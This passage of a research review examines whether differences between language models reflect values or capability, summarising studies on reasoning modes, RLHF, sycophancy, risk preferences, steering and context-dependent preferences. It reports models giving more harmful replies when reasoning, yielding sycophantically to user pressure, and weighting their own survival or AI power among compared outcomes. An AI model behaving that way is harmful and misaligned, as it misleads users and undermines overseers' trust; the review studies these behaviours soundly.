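Ajayi and colleagues changed the prompt along with the reasoning setting. With reasoning off, they told the models to reply only with "A" or "B", and with reasoning on, they told them to take their time. Developers also train models to reason, and can teach a model different habits in the two modes even though both use the same weights.

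*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of such differences. The study gave four Qwen3 models harmful requests and difficult mathematics problems, and used GPT-4.1 to rate the replies to the harmful requests on a five-point scale. The table shows the share of those replies that were rated 3 or higher and so counted as harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies, off → on | Mathematics accuracy, off → on |
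|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 15.4% → 22.9% | 8.3% → 35.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.8% → 15.7% | 15.0% → 43.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.6% → 23.1% | 11.7% → 42.9% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 7.4% → 14.1% | 41.7% → 42.1% |

In the last model, harmful replies nearly doubled although mathematics accuracy hardly changed, so better problem-solving is an unlikely cause. In the others, greater skill could explain some of the rise, since a more detailed answer to a harmful request may get a worse rating.

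The style of reasoning also mattered. Across eight models, the harmful share was about 10 points higher on average when Yan and colleagues inserted a sentence committing the model to a lazy approach, such as seeking simple confirmation, than when they inserted one telling it to avoid that approach. Reasoning can therefore change what a model is willing to do as well as what it can work out. It may affect opinions differently, since copies that Liu and colleagues trained to reason before answering amplified their training data much less.

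### Crossing size with training

Researchers can separate size from post-training by giving several sizes of model several amounts of the same training. The smallest such grid has four cells. Suppose these are the shares of answers that favour an outcome x:

| | Little training | Much training | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 54% | 62% | +8 |
| Large model | 59% | 77% | +18 |
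| Effect of size | +5 | +15 | |

A researcher who had only an old, small, lightly trained model and a new, large, heavily trained one would see a difference of 23 points and could not divide it. The grid shows that size alone adds 5 points, training alone adds 8, and the remaining 10 appear only when both change. This remainder is the interaction:

$$(77-59)-(62-54)=10.$$

The numbers in the table come from the guessing formula, with an underlying preference that training raises from 0.6 to 0.8 in both models. The change looks larger in the large model only because the small model guesses 60% of the time and the large one 10%, and guessing hides part of the change. An interaction in a grid can therefore come entirely from differences in how well the models read the items, so researchers still need control items in every cell.

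*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested models of several sizes, each with different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards answers people prefer. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell et al., 2023) did the same with eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and eleven amounts of RLHF, from 50 to 1,000 steps. All the training runs used the same feedback data.

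On BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, larger models gave more biased answers to ambiguous questions, but more RLHF made the largest model less biased. When the researchers also asked for an unbiased answer and had the model first write out how to give one, the largest model's bias fell by 84%, and bias decreased with model size instead of increasing.

Another of their tests shows the effect of size more clearly. Models filled in a missing pronoun in sentences about people in various jobs, and the researchers correlated the probability of a female pronoun with the share of women in each job. Without instructions, the correlation stayed near 0.5 at every size, so the models' default tendency hardly changed. As models grew, the correlation moved towards 0 if the prompt told them to avoid stereotypes and towards 1 if it told them to match employment statistics. The larger models were therefore better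 at following either instruction, which is a gain in capability. The amount of RLHF made no significant difference to the results of this test.

However, RLHF also teaches models to follow instructions, so the training axis of such a grid mixes changes in values with changes in capability.

A newer study covers more models but does not control their training. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 base and post-trained models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. The study asked each model factual questions it could answer, then added pressure towards a false answer, such as a claim that an expert believed it. Instruction tuning made some small models more likely to give in, but usually made large ones less likely to.

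They explain this by splitting the result in two. Let the truth margin $S_0$ be the logarithm of the probability of the true answer minus that of the false one, before any pressure. If pressure lowers the margin by an amount $D$, the model abandons the truth when

$$D > S_0.$$

If pressure lowers the truth margin by 1.5 in two models, one starting at 1 and the other at 2, only the first abandons its answer, although both are equally sensitive to pressure. De Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning helped mainly by raising the truth margin. Larger models had bigger margins with or without instruction tuning, but the larger instruction-tuned models were also less sensitive to pressure, while the larger base models were slightly more sensitive. A count of abandoned answers combines changes in margin and sensitivity, so a model that only knew the facts better would appear more resistant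 to pressure.

### Following a model through pretraining

A model's capability also grows during pretraining, before developers do most of their work on its values. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 saved versions of open models from 30 lines of development, 504 of them saved partway through pretraining. They gave each version a short moral story and a verdict they had prepared, presented as the model's own earlier answer. A simulated user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the researchers measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after the opposing opinion than after the neutral remark.

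If this tendency came from capability, it should grow during pretraining, but in Apertus 8B it moved between 0.08 and 0.26 with no lasting trend over 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), counting only versions that passed a comprehension check. Fine-tuning on demonstrations then raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was present from the first saved version and showed no lasting trend over 53 versions. In OLMo 3 7B, it jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, soon after the developers added instruction data to the last part of pretraining. These results fit changes in the data better than a gradual rise in capability, but the researchers did not vary the data themselves, so they cannot confirm the cause.

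These results concern one propensity, giving in to users, which is different from favouring an outcome. They also show that pretraining influences behaviour, so researchers can't attribute every change before post-training to capability alone.

### Training on skills alone

Training a model only on mathematics or code may be linked to different choices, even though it seems a direct way to raise capability without touching values. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles, based on three pairs presented in many ways. Leading models built for reasoning chose much like an agent that always takes the higher average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, while conversational models had correlations below 0.5. The same split appeared between versions of open models, and the researchers conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is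 probably the main cause.

They also fitted a formula that separates a model's attitude to risk from its decisiveness, meaning how reliably it picks the option it values more. A risk score of 1 is neutral, and higher scores mean the model favors risk. Decisiveness near 0 means random choice, and the fit capped it at 1,000.

| Model | Risk score | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
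| Qwen2.5 7B, conversational | 0.84 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematical | 0.85 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B, conversational | 0.94 | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 0.87 | 726 | 1,000 |
| OLMo 3 7B, conversational | 0.88 | 215 | 121 |
| OLMo 3 7B, reasoning | 1.33 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In both Qwen pairs, the models have nearly the same attitude to risk and differ almost entirely in decisiveness. The mathematical models look like different decision-makers mainly because they choose less randomly, which is a difference in coherence, not content. The OLMo models do differ in their risk scores, but the order reverses when they see a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities (1.25 for the conversational version and 0.73 for the reasoning one). A lasting attitude to risk should not depend on how the choices are presented. Ge and colleagues also warn against reading the fitted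 numbers too precisely.

The cause is uncertain as well. Ge and colleagues suspect that the OLMo versions diverged in the first stage of fine-tuning, because they saw no systematic effect of the later training stages. But Huang and Cai point out that the conversational version started from the reasoning version's fine-tuned checkpoint. Both versions therefore had that reasoning training, so they must have diverged afterwards.

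In a more controlled test, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on mathematics and measured the change in harmful replies. The harmful share rose by about 1 point after training on simple calculations and by about 5 points after training on GSM8K's word problems, which include worked solutions. As a control, they trained models on the same problems but had them copy out part of the text. The harmful share then fell by 0.05 points, whereas it rose by 5.27 points after training on the reasoning. Neither further training in general nor exposure to mathematical text can therefore explain the increase.

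### Why skills data can carry values

A worked solution shows how to approach a request as well as how to calculate. To test whether the approach matters, Yan and colleagues had a language model edit longer solutions to the GSM8K problems. One set took shortcuts, such as accepting a first guess without checking it, and the other had such habits removed. Harmful replies rose by about 15 points on average after training on the first set and by about 2 after training on the second. Both sets covered the same mathematics, so the difference came from the manner of reasoning. The effect varied a lot between models, and OLMo 2 1B showed almost no effect from either set.

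Correct answers can also convey values. If a model learns from textbook problems that the best gamble is the one with the highest average payoff, it learns to be neutral about risk as well as to calculate averages. A cautious person can do the same calculation and still take the smaller, certain sum. Values may also pass from the model that wrote the answers to the model trained on them. Liu and colleagues showed that training on mathematics answers written by opinionated models slightly shifted the trained models' opinions.

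Skills training does not always have such effects. Huang and Cai studied versions of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on mathematics, code or other tasks, without first learning from demonstrations. This training left the base model's pattern of yielding to pressure almost intact. They tested how well the base model's responses to pressure on each moral story predicted the final model's, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, the score was 0.94 for the version trained on mathematics and 0.91 for the version trained on code. It was 0.09 and 0.04 for the ordinary conversational and reasoning versions, which had learned from demonstrations.

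One explanation is that rewards for correct answers give a model less to imitate than worked solutions do. But the amount of training also differed between these versions, and a shorter run may have changed the model less.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with models that had learned compassion for animals before post-training. Later training for general helpfulness damaged their moral reasoning on English questions more than training on code did, but the difference disappeared on a multilingual benchmark. Researchers who want to raise capability without changing values therefore can't assume that general instruction data are neutral.

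### Changing activations instead of training

Activation steering alters a model's answers without changing its weights or its prompt. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates two kinds of text or choice, then add it to the activations while the model runs. In *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used steering to test whether four models' self-reported taste for risk changed together with their behavior. The models answered two questionnaires and played two games in which they could pursue larger rewards at a growing risk of loss.

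Directions built from descriptions of personality, including descriptions of risk-takers, shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never shifted behaviour beyond the range produced by random directions. Directions built from the model's own choices in a game shifted behaviour in all 16 tests and had little effect on questionnaire answers. They kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they did not capture a general taste for risk.

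Directions built from instructions about a game seemed to move both. But an instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also mentions a large quantity, and the steering might have made models favour bigger numbers whatever the risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve further directions from surface features such as task wording and quantity, and removed these components from the steering direction. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the original direction and the $\mathbf{q}_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the surface features, the cleaned direction is

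$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_i (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{q}_i)\,\mathbf{q}_i.$$

The cleaned directions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%), so most of what looked like a change in risk-taking may have been a response to cues about quantity. This control could also remove too much, since taking a risk in that game partly means flipping more cards.

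## Once capability is held fixed, is the remaining difference a difference in values?

Two equally capable models with the same values can still answer value questions differently because one refuses more often or is more likely to recognise that it is being tested. They may also differ in style, in how they react to a question's setting, or in persona, the character a model plays when it answers. Most chat models answer as a helpful assistant by default, but some prompts bring out other characters, and may do so more easily in one model than in another.

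Suppose a model plays character $k$ with probability $w_k$, and that character picks outcome x with probability $p_k$. The researcher observes

$$P_{\text{obs}} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

Suppose the assistant picks x 80% of the time and a blunt forum poster picks it 30% of the time. If an old model answers as the assistant 90% of the time and as the poster otherwise, it will pick x 75% of the time. A new model that answers as the assistant only 60% of the time will pick x 60% of the time. The rate has fallen by 15 points although neither character's preferences have changed. Control items would not reveal this, because both characters can read the question equally well.

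The values a model appears to hold can also depend on the length of its answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. They estimated each model's priorities among 301 values from its short decisions, and again from the order of the arguments in its longer answers. The two estimates correlated only weakly, and post-training improved the match modestly. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, since both estimates are noisy and an argument's position is an indirect sign of its importance. Still, a difference between two models in one-letter answers may not appear when they write at length.

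### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

If a model values an outcome, it might work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure from *Utility Engineering* with outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, so the models' choices were highly consistent.

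The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each task came in two versions, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

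The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice. The win rates exclude ties.

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
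| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, and Zhou and Ackerman tested several explanations. The outcomes were probably not too similar in utility, because larger utility gaps did not produce larger effects. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not produce an effect either. The models also had room to improve, because the effort instruction easily beat the ordinary prompt, yet texts written for a preferred outcome did no better than texts from the ordinary prompt.

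The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and a person who cares about pandas has no reason to write a better essay for an imaginary panda fund. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the promised consequence could affect the writing, but a trained aversion to harmful topics could produce that effect even if the model thought the competition was fictional. The experiment is therefore good evidence that forced-choice rankings don't predict effort in this setting, but weaker evidence that the models would not act on the same preferences if they believed the consequences were real.

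Other behaviour does follow stated preferences to some extent, as lying did in MASK. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### The same choice in different settings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, examined whether a model's preferences stay the same across tasks. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question appeared either on its own, as in *Utility Engineering*, or as a decision to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In the writing tasks, a line before the question introduced the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task before choosing.

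The models compared 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, power for AI systems, and their own survival. The overall ranking was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation stayed high because most of these changes were small compared with the distance between outcomes such as saving a life and owing money.

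The researchers also calculated exchange rates, the ratio of one outcome's utility to another's, with "no change" fixed at zero. If saving a life has a utility of 3 and receiving a million dollars has 1.5, the exchange rate is 2. If the money's utility falls to 0.75 in another context, the rate doubles to 4. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Sampling error alone would push this figure above 1, because it compares the highest and lowest of five estimates. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55.

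Some shifts affected outcomes that matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

In a separate test, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as which has "better vibes". For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly changed the choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. All five models favoured richer countries more, relative to their own average, when the question had no context. A question without context is therefore not a neutral baseline, and two models that answer it differently may agree in the settings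 where people use them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context in both experiments and Llama 3.1 8B the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend. But if more capable models adapt more to the task, a comparison in a single context will become less informative as models improve. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes what a model prefers or only its prediction of what the user expects.

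### Comparing statements with choices

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared the stated preferences of three of Anthropic's Claude models with the models' choices. Tagliabue and Dung wanted to find measures of welfare for AI systems, and they reasoned that if independent measures of a preference agree, they are probably measuring the same thing.

They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, then placed it in a virtual environment with four rooms of letters, one each for its favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In others, the criticism room paid 20 coins and the favourite room paid 2. Each condition had ten sessions per model, and the table shows the average number of letters read from the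 two rooms.

| | Claude Opus 4: favourite / criticism | Claude Sonnet 4: favourite / criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No coins | 4.6 / 2.0 | 9.8 / 2.3 |
| Favourite room costs most | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.8 / 3.6 |
| Criticism room pays most | 3.6 / 3.3 | 2.5 / 4.6 |

Opus 4 kept choosing its stated favourites even at ten times the price, while Sonnet 4 switched when criticism paid more. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference, taking 26% of its letters from the favourite room, compared with 25% expected by chance.

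These differences between models may come partly from capability. Sonnet 4 often got stuck in loops and did not understand that it could stay in a room and keep reading after paying once. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. The coins also had no stated use, so a model had no clear reason to save or earn them. Before concluding that Sonnet 4 cares less than Opus 4 about its favourite topics, a researcher would need to show that it could manage the coins equally well.

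In a second experiment, the models answered a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire. Small additions to the prompt, such as a request to put an emoji after every word, generally changed the scores. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether their methods measure welfare. They also say their results are not strong evidence that the models have preferences, if having preferences requires consciousness or a particular internal structure.

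Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, made a similar comparison with ten models and 47 people. Respondents completed a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values, then chose between actions that each expressed a different value, in situations taken from Reddit posts asking for advice. The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between their value profiles. But the questionnaire profiles correlated with the profiles from these choices at only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each correlation compares just ten numbers, so the gap between models and people is weak evidence of a real difference.

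An action that expresses power or hedonism may be poor advice in most of these situations, so any sensible adviser would avoid it whatever their own values. This explanation is simpler than the one the paper's title suggests, that models know what is right and fail to do it. It would also explain why the average profile of the human participants matched that of the models at 0.99. If it is correct, the near-perfect agreement between models shows that they give similar advice, and the low correlation with the questionnaire does not show that they act against their values.

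### What counts as a model's value?

Whether a difference that remains at equal capability is a difference in values depends partly on what a value is. One view is that stable, consistent choices are enough. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences as stable dispositions to choose one thing over another, which avoids any question about consciousness. The 20 models tested had to carry out the tasks they chose, so each choice had a consequence. Models strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Other things being equal, they would choose such a question only about 14% of the time. Many preferences were similar across developers and had no obvious source in training, and they became stronger and more consistent as capability rose.

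There is also evidence that such choices depend on the model's internal representation of how good an option is. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict which tasks a model would choose. They then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for another. Depending on the sign and strength of this change, Google's Gemma 3 27B chose the first task anywhere from about 1% to about 99% of the time.

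This view would be hard to defend if consistent choices in one format failed to predict choices in others. Finer rankings already fail in this way, as the results on context and answer length show, but broad rankings do so much less. A defender can reply that a disposition limited to one format is still a disposition, but it would be too narrow to meet the first section's definition of a value.

On a stricter view, a value must influence what a model does in different contexts. This requirement fits the main reason for studying AI values, since a ranking that never affects behaviour is unlikely to cause harm. The incentive experiment best supports the requirement, because a researcher who didn't apply it would have credited the seven models with motives that had no visible effect on their work.

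Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence that this stricter standard can be met. They estimated how much weight three models gave to their own payoff, another player's payoff, equality and the environment. Estimates from ten established choice tasks and five new ones did not consistently predict how the models played three games of cooperation. But estimates fitted to one game partly predicted play in the others.

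Requiring values to influence action can also be too strict. People often fail to act on what they sincerely value, and a test that few people could pass would not be a fair test of whether a model has values. The case for the requirement would weaken if rankings that fail as incentives reliably predicted other important behaviour, such as the advice a model gives, because the problem would then be the use of effort as the measure.

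A third view is that a model can express many characters and has no single set of values. Pretraining text comes from people with very different outlooks, and a model learns to continue all of it. In the probing study, an instruction to play an evil persona reversed many of the model's preferences, which then had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences shared by all the personas and found no clear sign of them.

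An actor who plays a villain still has values, so instructed role-play is weak evidence for this view on its own. The shifts between writing tasks are stronger evidence, because nobody told those models to become someone else. But people have values and their choices also depend on context, so sensitivity to context doesn't rule out values. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models, like people, were more likely to pick a premium product after cues about pleasure, such as describing a purchase as a special treat, than after cues about practical use. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick it after the pleasure cues.

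Preferences that persisted across personas and tasks would count against the many-characters view. The stable ordering of very different outcomes is a partial example. But even if the view is right, researchers can compare two models one character at a time. In the example at the start of this section, they would measure $p_k$ separately for the assistant and the forum poster, and find that only the mix of characters had changed. Users would still notice the difference, and a developer might well want to correct it.

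### Can capability and values be separated at all?

A model can't favour an outcome that it doesn't understand. If it has no grasp of what a carbon tax is, it has no attitude towards one, so it makes no sense to ask what it would prefer if only its capability changed. This is a deeper problem than measurement error, because some understanding of an outcome is part of having a preference about it.

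Even when a model does understand the options, its choices do not reveal its values and its decision-making ability independently. Abels and colleagues use a standard rule in which the probability of choosing action $a$ depends on its utility $U(a)$ and on a precision $\beta$:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}.$$

Doubling every utility and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a model with strong preferences and imprecise choices looks the same as one with preferences half as strong and choices twice as precise. The researchers therefore make the weights on money, equality and the environment add up to 1. This lets them compare how much weight two models give the environment relative to money, but not how strong the models' preferences are overall.

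Poor planning can also be mistaken for a difference in values. Suppose two models care only about their own catch. Taking 10 fish now destroys the stock, while taking 6 leaves enough to take 6 again in each of the next two rounds. A model that plans ahead takes 6 each round, for a total of 18, and one that considers only the current round takes 10. The better planner will appear to care about the environment. But in a one-round game, planning makes no difference and both will take 10, so a model that takes 6 must have another reason for restraint. The games in the study lasted from one to five rounds, and the researchers estimated planning and preferences together, so that uncertainty about one carried over into the estimate of the other.

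Values and capability are only partly separated here, but that is enough for many comparisons. The measure of values can still reflect some capability, as long as both models understand the outcomes in question and their remaining difference in ability is too small to account for the difference in their choices.

The reply works only if models with the same understanding can favour different things, and there is good evidence that they can. The evil persona and the default assistant run on the same weights and have the same knowledge. Gilg and colleagues had both personas give harmful and harmless responses, and used the probe to score how favourably the model represented each. The harmless responses scored 4.52 higher under the assistant, and the harmful ones 1.15 higher under the evil persona. A probe based on a separate model that only encodes text did not show this reversal, so the wording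 of the conversations is unlikely to explain it.

Huang and colleagues compared recognising a value with acting on it. When they asked four models to pick the action that best expressed a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell when the models had to play a person who held that value. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the value of achievement. Because the questions were the same, a failure to understand the actions is unlikely to explain the drop, but a weakness at role-play could.

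Separation by degree limits researchers to outcomes that both models understand. These tend to be simple and familiar, but the models may differ most on complicated ones. If only the newer model understands an outcome, the older one has no preference about it to compare, so researchers can report what the newer model favours but not whether its values have changed.
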